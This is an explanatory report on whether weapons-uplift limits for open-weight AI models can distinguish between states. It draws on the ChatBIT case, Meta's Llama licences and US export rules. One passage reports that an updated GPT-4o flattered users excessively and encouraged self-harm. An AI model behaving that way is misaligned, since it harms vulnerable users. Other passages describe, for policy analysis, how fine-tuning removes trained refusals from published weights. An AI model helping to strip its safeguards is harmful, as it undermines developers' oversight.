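# Open-weight AI models and whether weapons-uplift limits can distinguish between states

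## What does a developer lose control of when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter on their own machines. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it when combined with a small amount of code. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer controls or authorizes, and customers reach it only through an account or a programming interface (API). Several developers have set limits on how much a model may help someone build a weapon. Most ways of enforcing such a limit on a hosted model depend on running the servers.

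In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (roughly 65 gigabytes), which fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Anyone who copies the file gets the result of the model's training without repeating it, and that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for one chip.

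A model can be open-weight without being fully open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many developers call a release open while withholding the training data or the full code. Outsiders could not rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can run it and retrain it for new purposes, which is what a weapons program would want.

Uplift is how much closer a model brings an actor to a harmful goal than the actor could get without it. It depends on the actor as much as on the model. An explanation of standard laboratory technique may help a beginner a great deal but be no help to an institute whose staff teach the subject. Much of the concern is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The actor might be a lone amateur, an armed group, or a state program, meaning a weapons effort that a government runs or funds.

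A threshold is a level of capability or uplift, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that sets such thresholds in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker in a given area than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is sufficiently far below the company's red lines.

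A state-program threshold is a level of uplift to governments' weapons programs that triggers safeguards or stops a release. It could cover every government's program or only some. To cover only some, a developer would need a way to tell governments apart once the model was in use.

### What a host can do, and what remains after the download

A developer that hosts its model can check who is asking, so it could try to help a vaccine laboratory in an allied country while refusing a weapons institute in a hostile one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists customer checks among the things an API makes possible, but these checks can be crude. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United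 States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check who uses the model. It can ask people to register before they download, but anyone who registers can pass the file on, and the copy works just as well for whoever receives it. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online forum on national-security law, export controls on open models would force developers to run identity checks and would destroy the core of open access.

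A host can also refuse connections or payments from a whole country. Users can get around the block by routing their traffic through somewhere else, but this takes some effort, and the host can keep tightening the block. Once the files are published, people can simply copy them across borders. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observes that a state wishing to keep foreign open models away from its citizens would have to restrict websites itself. The practical power to block thus moves toward the importing government, which has no reason to use it if it wants the model for its weapons program.

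The developer also loses control of filters, which are separate programs a host can run to read each request and answer and stop the dangerous ones. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this valuable, but anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly argue, in a joint paper summarized in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff can install filters and may well want to, but a weapons institute can leave them out.

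A company that hosts a model can find patterns in its logs that no single request reveals, and can close accounts in response. OpenAI told the US government that it and Microsoft had detected, studied and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. It said it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting OpenAI. NTIA cites OpenAI's comment but also infers from it that adversaries may use hosted models even when open ones are available.

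When a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no logs of what users do with the model on their own machines, and it cannot cut off a user by closing an account. It may know how often people download the model. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI cannot tell from a figure like that which downloaders work for a government or what they did after downloading the model.

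Finally, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer correct or withdraw every copy of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could not have done for all users of gpt-oss-120b, because that model's weights are public. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but the repair reaches only those who choose to install it, and a user who values the flaw will keep the old file. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The official release eventually came down, but copies still circulate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge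 that taking a file off its main page makes it harder for casual users to find, but this is a small obstacle for a state program, which needs only one copy and can make it on the day of release.

### Recall, observation and alteration

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the file, the developer cannot observe its use, and users can alter its safeguards. These losses of control can occur separately, though people tend to conflate them. Some developers offer fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, as a hosted service. Researchers have used such services to remove safeguards, but the developer can still see the training jobs and stop them. A host that promises not to keep logs gives up observation but can still withdraw the model. Nobody could recall a published model even if it resisted every attempt to alter it.

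A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a document from the Beijing-based Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, says that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that no one can roll back all existing copies. A developer that only hosts its model can correct an underestimate of the model's uplift when evidence comes in, but one that publishes the weights has to make its estimate beforehand. That estimate has to hold for as long as the model is useful to anyone, including after users have found better ways of working with it.

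According to NTIA, US developers cannot determine when or how "countries of concern" (the US government's term for certain rival states) use published weights in military and intelligence research, because users can run the weights locally. Cases occasionally become public, such as the reported Chinese military use of Meta's Llama models, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that little is happening. A developer could publish a model that crosses its own state-program threshold in practice and never find out.

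A developer ought to decide what to test based on how users can alter the published model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This trained refusal is part of the weights, so users cannot simply switch it off like a filter, but they can remove it by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that users have already made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protections against tampering can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one attempt to make it harder. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakens safeguards unintentionally.

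A test of the model as shipped is therefore weak evidence about the model a determined government would run. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's policy requires the company to test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning internal copies, using its own advanced training methods, to be as dangerous as it could make them in biological and chemical risk and in cyber risk. It then tested whether they reached "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger measures. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did not. OpenAI also found that, on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without such tuning.

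This is a much better test than questioning the version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, and it probably covers most of what an outsider could do at the time. It is less informative about state programs, because a government laboratory may hold experimental records that no AI developer has seen and could train a published model on them. OpenAI could imitate a skilled attacker, but it could not test the effect of training on data it did not have.

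### No condition on who the user is

After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot use the model itself to enforce weapons limits that depend on who the user is. A model computes its output from the input and its weights. This computation is the same in every country, and no step of it verifies the user's identity. A developer could train a model to refuse anyone who claims to work for a particular government, but a weapons scientist could leave out that information, and fine-tuning could remove the refusal anyway. A developer could also encrypt the weights and give keys only to chosen governments, but then the model would not be open-weight.

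This claim applies only to the model itself. Governments can still prosecute people, restrict chip sales or watch for purchases of nuclear material, none of which requires control of the weights. Users also don't all benefit equally from open weights. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. But Tse and colleagues say that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and that misuse risk at the frontier is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. A rich adversary can meet these requirements as easily as a rich ally, though a poor or heavily sanctioned state may not be able to.

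The way published weights spread does not by itself show that a developer must count uplift to every state's weapons program equally. A developer might accept that publication will reach both an ally and an adversary and still hold that the ally's gain does no harm. It would then decide whether to publish based on what the adversary gains. Judging whether this view is defensible requires premises about the weapons programs themselves.

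### When a state-program threshold decides the matter

Suppose a developer sets one limit on CBRN uplift to novices and another on uplift to state programs, and withholds a model's weights if it exceeds either. The state-program limit then changes the decision only when a model exceeds it but stays within the novice limit, because exceeding the novice limit is already enough to keep the weights private.

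Models may reach the novice limit before the state limit. A novice lacks things a state program has had for decades, such as basic technique and someone to ask when an experiment fails, and a model trained largely on public text is well suited to supplying them. To help a state program, a model must offer something the program's own specialists cannot readily work out.

Open release makes the novice limit even stricter. If a hosted model crosses the limit, the developer can add filters and customer checks and keep offering it. Those measures stop working once others have the weights, so a developer that wants to respect its limit has to withhold the weights unless they contain some protection that survives modification. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for action on open-weight models, because the same dangerous capability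 is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse. Lowering the novice threshold leaves fewer models that only a state-program threshold would catch.

The remaining cases would involve help that is useless without a staff and a production plant. A model might find faults in a large simulation code, or improve a production process that a weapons program already runs. Nuclear weapons are perhaps the clearest example, since a novice with excellent instructions still has no fissile material. A model's size could have a similar effect if only governments, and not amateurs, could run it, although amateurs could still use it through a company that hosts the published weights for paying customers.

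The number of models that fall into this gap is unknown. NTIA could not say how much open models add to military and intelligence research overall, or how much US open models support AI development in countries of concern. It expected countries to differ in how much they rely on those models rather than domestic research.

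## What did researchers linked to China's military do with Llama, and how did Meta respond?

In June 2024, six researchers in China described how they had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work, from one of Meta's Llama models. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but the weights were already in circulation, so the researchers needed no further help from Meta.

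Two English-language accounts of the case appeared on November 1, 2024. Pomfret and Pang reported it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Cheung (2024) analyzed the same paper and several others in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. The accounts are not independent, because Pomfret and Pang quote Cheung as an expert. He told them this was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes.

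### How the researchers made ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites and is unrelated to open-source software. They argued that existing language models made up facts too often for military analysts to rely on them, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Llama model with 13 billion weights.

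Pomfret and Pang count three institutions behind the paper, two of them under the academy, but the journal's record lists four units. Three authors, including the first-named, Zhang Huaping, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one was at Minzu University of China. Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei were at two separate units of the academy. The journal belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but the project had a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation. Cheung's statement that researchers from the academy developed ChatBIT is therefore a little too simple. The mix of affiliations also matters for screening users, because a developer that refused every applicant with a military address would still have admitted a university professor with a civilian grant, who could have shared the file with his co-authors.

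Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when he describes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of fine-tuning a model with fewer computing resources. Suppose one layer of a model holds a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, or 25 million numbers. The user leaves this table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, one of 5,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,000. Multiplying these two gives a correction the size of the original table, which the user adds to it. The user therefore trains only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the layer.

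Even without this technique, fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a chatbot that university researchers made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Training took eight graphics processors one day and cost around $300. By LMSYS's figures, Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours to train LLaMA-13B itself, roughly 700 times as many. ChatBIT's dataset had a similar number of records to Vicuna's, so unless its records were much longer, its fine-tuning cost was probably of the same order of magnitude.

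Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B on military questions and report that ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures. The paper's abstract names these as BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, although Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had not elaborated on how they defined performance. All four measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. If the reference is "the laboratory is in Maryland", the answer "the laboratory is in Virginia" matches four of the five words and three of the four adjacent pairs, but it is wrong. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. The evidence would be weaker still if the reference answers came from the same collection as the training records, since ChatBIT would have learned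 their phrasing.

Cheung also describes two examples the researchers gave. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. ChatBIT also explained some metrics for evaluating weapons systems more fully. It makes sense for an intelligence assistant to provide this information, but an analyst could find out what the laboratory works on with a search engine.

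The comparison with Vicuna cannot show how much the PLA gained from Llama, because ChatBIT and Vicuna both started from LLaMA-13B and any difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. Measuring the uplift from Llama would require comparing analysts using ChatBIT with analysts who had only search engines and whatever Chinese models they could get. None of the published accounts of ChatBIT includes such a comparison.

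In a passage that Pomfret and Pang quote, the researchers said that after further refinement they would apply ChatBIT to intelligence analysis and also explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), from one of the two academy units behind ChatBIT, were more cautious. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research*, published in the same issue of the journal, they judged that models handling sound and images were still some way from direct use in their field.

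### Two errors in the retellings

Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 and say that Meta released it in February 2023. But Meta launched the first Llama that month, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026), and Llama 2 came later. Zhang and colleagues call their base LLaMA-13B, the same name that LMSYS used in March 2023 for the model underlying Vicuna. Cheung makes a similar mistake. He describes the 13-billion-weight model as based on Llama 2, but he traces it to a Meta paper of February 27, 2023 and gives it a training corpus of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), both of which are details of the first Llama.

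RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, was still repeating the mistake in July 2025, when it named the base model as Llama-2-13b. Correcting it makes ChatBIT look less advanced, since ChatBIT used Meta's first generation of Llama, and Meta had reached Llama 3.2 by the time of the Reuters report.

The other error concerns a 90% figure that seems to come from Vicuna's launch. LMSYS put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Although the score compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was only the judge, Cheung, citing LMSYS, wrote that Vicuna had allegedly achieved roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90%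 as capable as "ChatGPT-4".

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* applies the figure to ChatBIT itself, putting it at around 90% of GPT-4's performance. Zhang and colleagues claim only that ChatBIT beat Vicuna at answering questions about military matters. That comparison doesn't measure ChatBIT's overall performance, because a chatbot trained on one subject can beat a general one at that subject while being worse at everything else.

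### Jamming, simulated forces and policing

Pomfret and Pang also describe a paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aerospace group that the United States has designated as having ties to the PLA. AVIC researchers used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, in which an aircraft protects itself by jamming enemy radar.

Cheung explains that Llama chose the broad settings for disrupting the radar, while a separate program adjusted the jamming from moment to moment as the enemy maneuvered. The second program learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In one simulation, the combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31%. This is the closest these papers come to measuring a military benefit. But researchers define the reward themselves, and the gain would carry over to a real aircraft only to the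 extent that the simulator resembles a real radar and a real opponent. The result also doesn't show that the system needed Llama, since another language model might have chosen the settings just as well.

Cheung found further work at an institute of NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer under US sanctions. Researchers there explored using Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that troops train against. The model would vary the units' behavior and help them react to terrain and threats. Pomfret and Pang mention a separate June 2024 paper in which researchers described using Llama for "intelligence policing". According to Cheung, places including Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying police uses such as summarizing incident reports and classifying events.

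None of this shows that the PLA was using such a tool. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, and neither China's defense ministry nor the institutions answered their questions. The researchers had not specified whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Cheung reports that the academy's experts considered it ready for deployment, but they were judging a product they had developed. He concludes that Llama adaptations are improving China's national defense, although the results he describes come from experiments and simulations.

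The papers cover intelligence, jamming, training simulations and police work, not CBRN weapons. They can show that published weights reach a rival's military researchers, but not whether any Llama model would cross a state-program threshold for CBRN uplift. They may also be unrepresentative, because a military has good reason to keep its most useful systems out of journals, while researchers have an incentive to present a modest experiment as a success. The true benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than the papers suggest.

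### Meta's answers

When Reuters asked about the papers, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's policy did prohibit this use, but that had no effect on the copy the researchers held. The Reuters reporters, Pomfret and Pang, noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. ChatBIT is publicly known only because six people chose to describe it in a journal.

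GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* adds that Meta said it had taken unspecified action against the developers. Pomfret and Pang report only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with ChatBIT. She called its 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. Her comparison mixes two stages of training. A model learns language and general knowledge in the first stage, which takes trillions of tokens. Meta had already done this training, and the researchers received the results with the weights. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and needs far less data. Vicuna was fine-tuned on 70,000 conversations, so 100,000 records is an ordinary amount. Pineau may still have been right about ChatBIT's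 capabilities, given its small lead over Vicuna and the age of its base model.

Meta's third response, as quoted by GZERO Media, was that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version of an American open-source model" was irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. "Outdated" is a fair description of the model used for ChatBIT, but more than one version was involved, since the AVIC and NORINCO researchers had used Llama 2.

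Meta's figure for Chinese investment does not establish that Llama was irrelevant, because that depends on what the researchers would have done without it. A free model can save a particular team months of work even in a country that spends a great deal on AI. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar conclusion to Meta's for a different reason. He told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists collaborate too closely with their American counterparts. His argument concerns whether China can be excluded and does not address how much it would lose if it were.

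### Opening Llama to the United States and its allies

On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg listed 14 partner companies and some of their projects. Oracle was using Llama to synthesize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which prepares data and builds AI systems, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

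The work behind Meta's announcement began before the Reuters report, although the timing makes it look like a reply. On an October 30 earnings call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company was working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government (Meta, 2024). DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils Defense Llama large language model* (2024) reported on November 4 that Scale AI had configured and fine-tuned its military version of Llama 3 over the previous year, and that officials were already trying it on several classified networks. Lockheed Martin, another of the partners, said more than 40,000 of its employees were already using a text-analysis tool that its engineers had built with Llama.

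The military partnerships were not an improvised response to ChatBIT, but Meta may have chosen the date of the announcement, or some of its wording, with the Reuters story in mind. Reuters had asked the company for comment before publishing, possibly before the earnings call.

Meta's announcement was partly in tension with its answer to Reuters. It had dismissed an old Llama as irrelevant to China's military, and was now recommending newer ones to the American military as useful. These claims could both be true, since Llama 3 was much newer than the model behind ChatBIT. But Meta had published the weights of Llama 3 too, so a Chinese analyst who could obtain them would have access to whatever the model offered an American analyst.

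Meta gave the US agencies permission to use Llama, along with help from its partners. Some of the resulting products are exclusive. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes its model as available only in controlled US government environments. Scale AI can restrict access to its fine-tuned version because it has not released those weights, but it can't restrict access to the published Llama 3 weights it started from.

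By the end of 2024, Meta had extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. On September 23, 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government.

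These announcements gave some states permission that others lacked, but they did not restrict access to the model. Until September 2025, as far as Meta had announced, the French military had no more permission to use Llama than the PLA did. A French ministry would probably have respected that restriction, but the researchers behind ChatBIT evidently did not. Such a rule mainly holds back states inclined to follow it, so Meta's successive extensions removed a restriction from friendly governments without changing China's practical access.

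Kaplan recommends Llama to governments because they can download it and run it without passing sensitive data to an outside AI provider. They can also fine-tune it on their own secret material, host it at various levels of classification and put it on devices in the field. Any army that has the weights gets these same advantages, which is why access is so hard to limit to some states.

Meta continued to release open-weight models after this episode. Fortune reports that the company released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, while Zuckerberg argued for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete.

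### Chinese models in Chinese military work

PLA units can now choose Chinese open-weight models instead of American ones. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security firm Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined Chinese military publications, patent applications and purchasing records. By late May 2025 she had found over 150 references to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the purchasing records of the PLA and China's defense industry, some of them from the same documents. The earliest dated from February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and most appeared between March and May. DeepSeek came up far more often than the other Chinese models she looked for.

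The records do not show whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence. Haver judges that it probably was, because the contractor TRS claimed to have built an open-source intelligence model on DeepSeek's technology and supplied it to military customers. TRS listed the PLA's National Defense University and several defense departments among those customers. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

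Chinese military researchers evidently continued to treat Llama as one of the models available to them after domestic models improved. In December 2024, about six weeks after the Reuters report, the academy unit where ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong worked filed a patent application that listed him as an inventor. It proposed fine-tuning a general model to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and it mentioned Llama along with several Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Two months earlier, the National University of Defense Technology had filed an application for processing satellite imagery that repeatedly mentioned Llama 2. The PLA may never have built either system, since a patent application only shows that someone wants to protect an idea.

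Haver considers it unclear how effective any of this will be. She describes possible outcomes ranging from significantly better intelligence to serious failures, and argues that the result depends partly on whether the PLA can assess its own experiments accurately. A tool that produces fluent but false summaries could leave commanders worse informed. In February 2024, some PLA researchers warned that the limitations of systems like ChatGPT could have catastrophic consequences in command and control.

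Work of this kind has continued since Haver's report. In *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法*, Li, Liu and Zheng (2026) adapted a small general-purpose language model to identify people, organizations and places in open-source material. Two of the three worked at a unit under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The researchers report building an effective specialist system at little cost. As with ChatBIT, they evaluated their own system on a routine information task far removed from weapons design.

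Chinese alternatives to Llama existed before the ChatBIT paper. Haver found that in October 2023 DataExa, a Chinese defense contractor, described a platform for building its military model that combined Llama with other open models. These included ChatGLM, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A video the following month showed DataExa's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. If the ChatBIT researchers had been unable to get Llama, they could probably have started from ChatGLM instead. The resulting chatbot might have been worse, or perhaps better, since their questions were about military matters in Chinese.

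## Can a licence or an export law keep published weights from some countries?

A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its model. An export law is a government's rule on what may leave the country, backed by fines and prison. Either can exclude specific countries, but neither changes the file. They deter people who have something to lose by disobeying, and a foreign weapons laboratory usually has little to fear from a Californian court or the US Commerce Department.

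### What Meta's licence forbids, and to whom

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives users a free, worldwide right to run, copy, alter and pass on the model. In return, they must obey the law, including trade law, and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. That policy prohibits using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for activities covered by US arms-export rules or US statutes against biological and chemical weapons.

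This ban covers uses and does not mention any state. Taken alone, it resembles a neutral threshold, because an American missile designer who used Llama at work would breach it just as a Chinese one would. Meta later lifted the ban for the United States and named allies, which made the rule depend on the state as well as the use. Meta did not have to name China, because any state it left off the list stayed under the original ban. Under the permissions Meta had announced by September 2025, India's army and Brazil's were in the same legal position as China's.

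US sanctions and export rules name particular countries and organizations. Under the trade-law clause in Llama's licence, a user who breaks those rules also breaks the contract with Meta.

A developer can therefore write a licence that distinguishes between states as finely as it likes. Enforcing the distinction is much harder.

### What Meta could do about a breach

If Meta learns that a user has broken the terms, it can terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But termination does not remove the user's copy, and a laboratory that ignored the ban on military use can also ignore the duty to delete.

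Meta could also sue for breach of contract in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the agreement. If it sued the Academy of Military Science over ChatBIT, the academy could claim immunity as part of a foreign state under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which bars most US lawsuits against foreign governments. The act has exceptions, including one for commercial activity and one for states that waive their immunity. Meta might argue that the academy waived it by using files whose terms name a Californian court, but US judges read implied waivers narrowly.

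Even if Meta won, it would need someone to enforce the judgment. No American official can search a computer in Beijing, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order its own country's military to delete weights it finds useful. Meta would also struggle to prove a financial loss, because it gives Llama away.

A copyright suit would not depend on whether the academy agreed to the contract. But US copyright law protects works by human authors, and it is unsettled whether weights set by a training algorithm qualify. The law also generally does not cover copying that happens entirely abroad, so Meta might have to sue in China under Chinese law.

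Better drafting would not remove these obstacles, because they come from who and where the user is. They would also apply to any ban on military use that Meta attached to Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August 2026.

Licences restrain users within reach of the courts. An American defence contractor has lawyers who read the terms and assets that Meta could pursue. A website that hosts copies of the weights may take them down if Meta complains.

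These restraints become weak once a copy gets out, as happened with the first Llama. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for noncommercial research. It screened applicants one by one, which is stricter than anything it did for later Llama models. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading. The leaked files included LLaMA-13B, the model behind ChatBIT.

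### The clause that leaves out Europeans

Meta has also used a licence to exclude people by location. Its use policy for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which accept images as well as text, withholds the licence's rights from individuals domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use a finished product that someone else has built with the models.

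Meta had said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, so the clause was probably meant to limit Meta's own legal exposure. It may work well for that purpose even if some Europeans ignore it, because Meta only needs to be able to show that it did not offer the model in Europe. A large European company would also not want to build a product on a model it had no right to use, because regulators, customers and Meta could hold that against it.

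A limit on weapons uplift has a different aim, and it fails if even one capable weapons program gets the model, whatever the licence said. The clause is good evidence that a territorial restriction can change what law-abiding companies do, but weak evidence that it could keep weights from a hostile government.

Together, Meta's terms allowed a Chinese company to use the multimodal Llama 3.2 models for civilian work, as long as it complied with trade law, but barred a French company from doing the same. The choice of which countries to exclude had nothing to do with military risk.

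### The exclusion for "published" technology

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of most goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company may need a licence to export a controlled item, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The regulations are designed to treat destinations differently, so a company may be free to export a machine tool to Japan but forbidden to export the same tool to Iran.

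Published material is not subject to the EAR, so nobody needs a licence from BIS to send it anywhere. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as "published" when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include putting it in an open library, distributing it at a conference, and posting it on a website that the public can visit.

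Publishing model weights usually takes them out of export law as well as out of the developer's control. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, sending them to a Chinese institute is an export that BIS can regulate. Once the company posts them for everyone, the institute can download them, and no exporter needs permission under these rules.

The phrase about further dissemination makes the developer's licence relevant. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale's summary of a rule on AI exports, says many open-weight models would escape the new controls, "depending on the terms of their license". Meta lets Llama users pass the weights on but requires them to include the licence agreement, which binds all users to its use policy. A lawyer could argue that these terms restrict only use, not dissemination, or that a ban on whole categories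 of user also restricts dissemination.

The wording creates an awkward choice for a developer that wants to keep its weights from some countries. Suppose it published them with a clause forbidding anyone to pass them to recipients in China. Because that clause restricts further dissemination, the weights might no longer count as published, and export law could then apply to them. The developer might then need BIS's permission to post the file on a site open to Chinese visitors. If it left the clause out, it would remain free to publish, but export law would not help it keep the weights from China.

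### How the United States briefly controlled closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that dealt directly with model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It justified the controls partly by the danger of weapons of mass destruction, citing a Department of Homeland Security finding that advances in AI may lower the barriers to developing such weapons for both state and non-state actors. The US government thus had something close to a state-program threshold in mind, though it measured computing power rather than uplift.

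The rule created a new export-control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip running at full speed performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so reaching that threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, less than a tenth of the threshold.

For closed weights above the limit, the rule distinguished between states in a way that is impossible with published weights. According to a summary from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. By default, BIS would approve applications for 18 named places, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and refuse applications for anywhere else. The law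 firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that an exception let exporters send weights to users in those 18 places without applying for a licence.

By September 2025, Meta had extended military use of Llama only to the United States and to countries among the 18 on BIS's list. That list left out Poland, a NATO member, and Israel, a close American partner, so it did not simply divide allies from adversaries.

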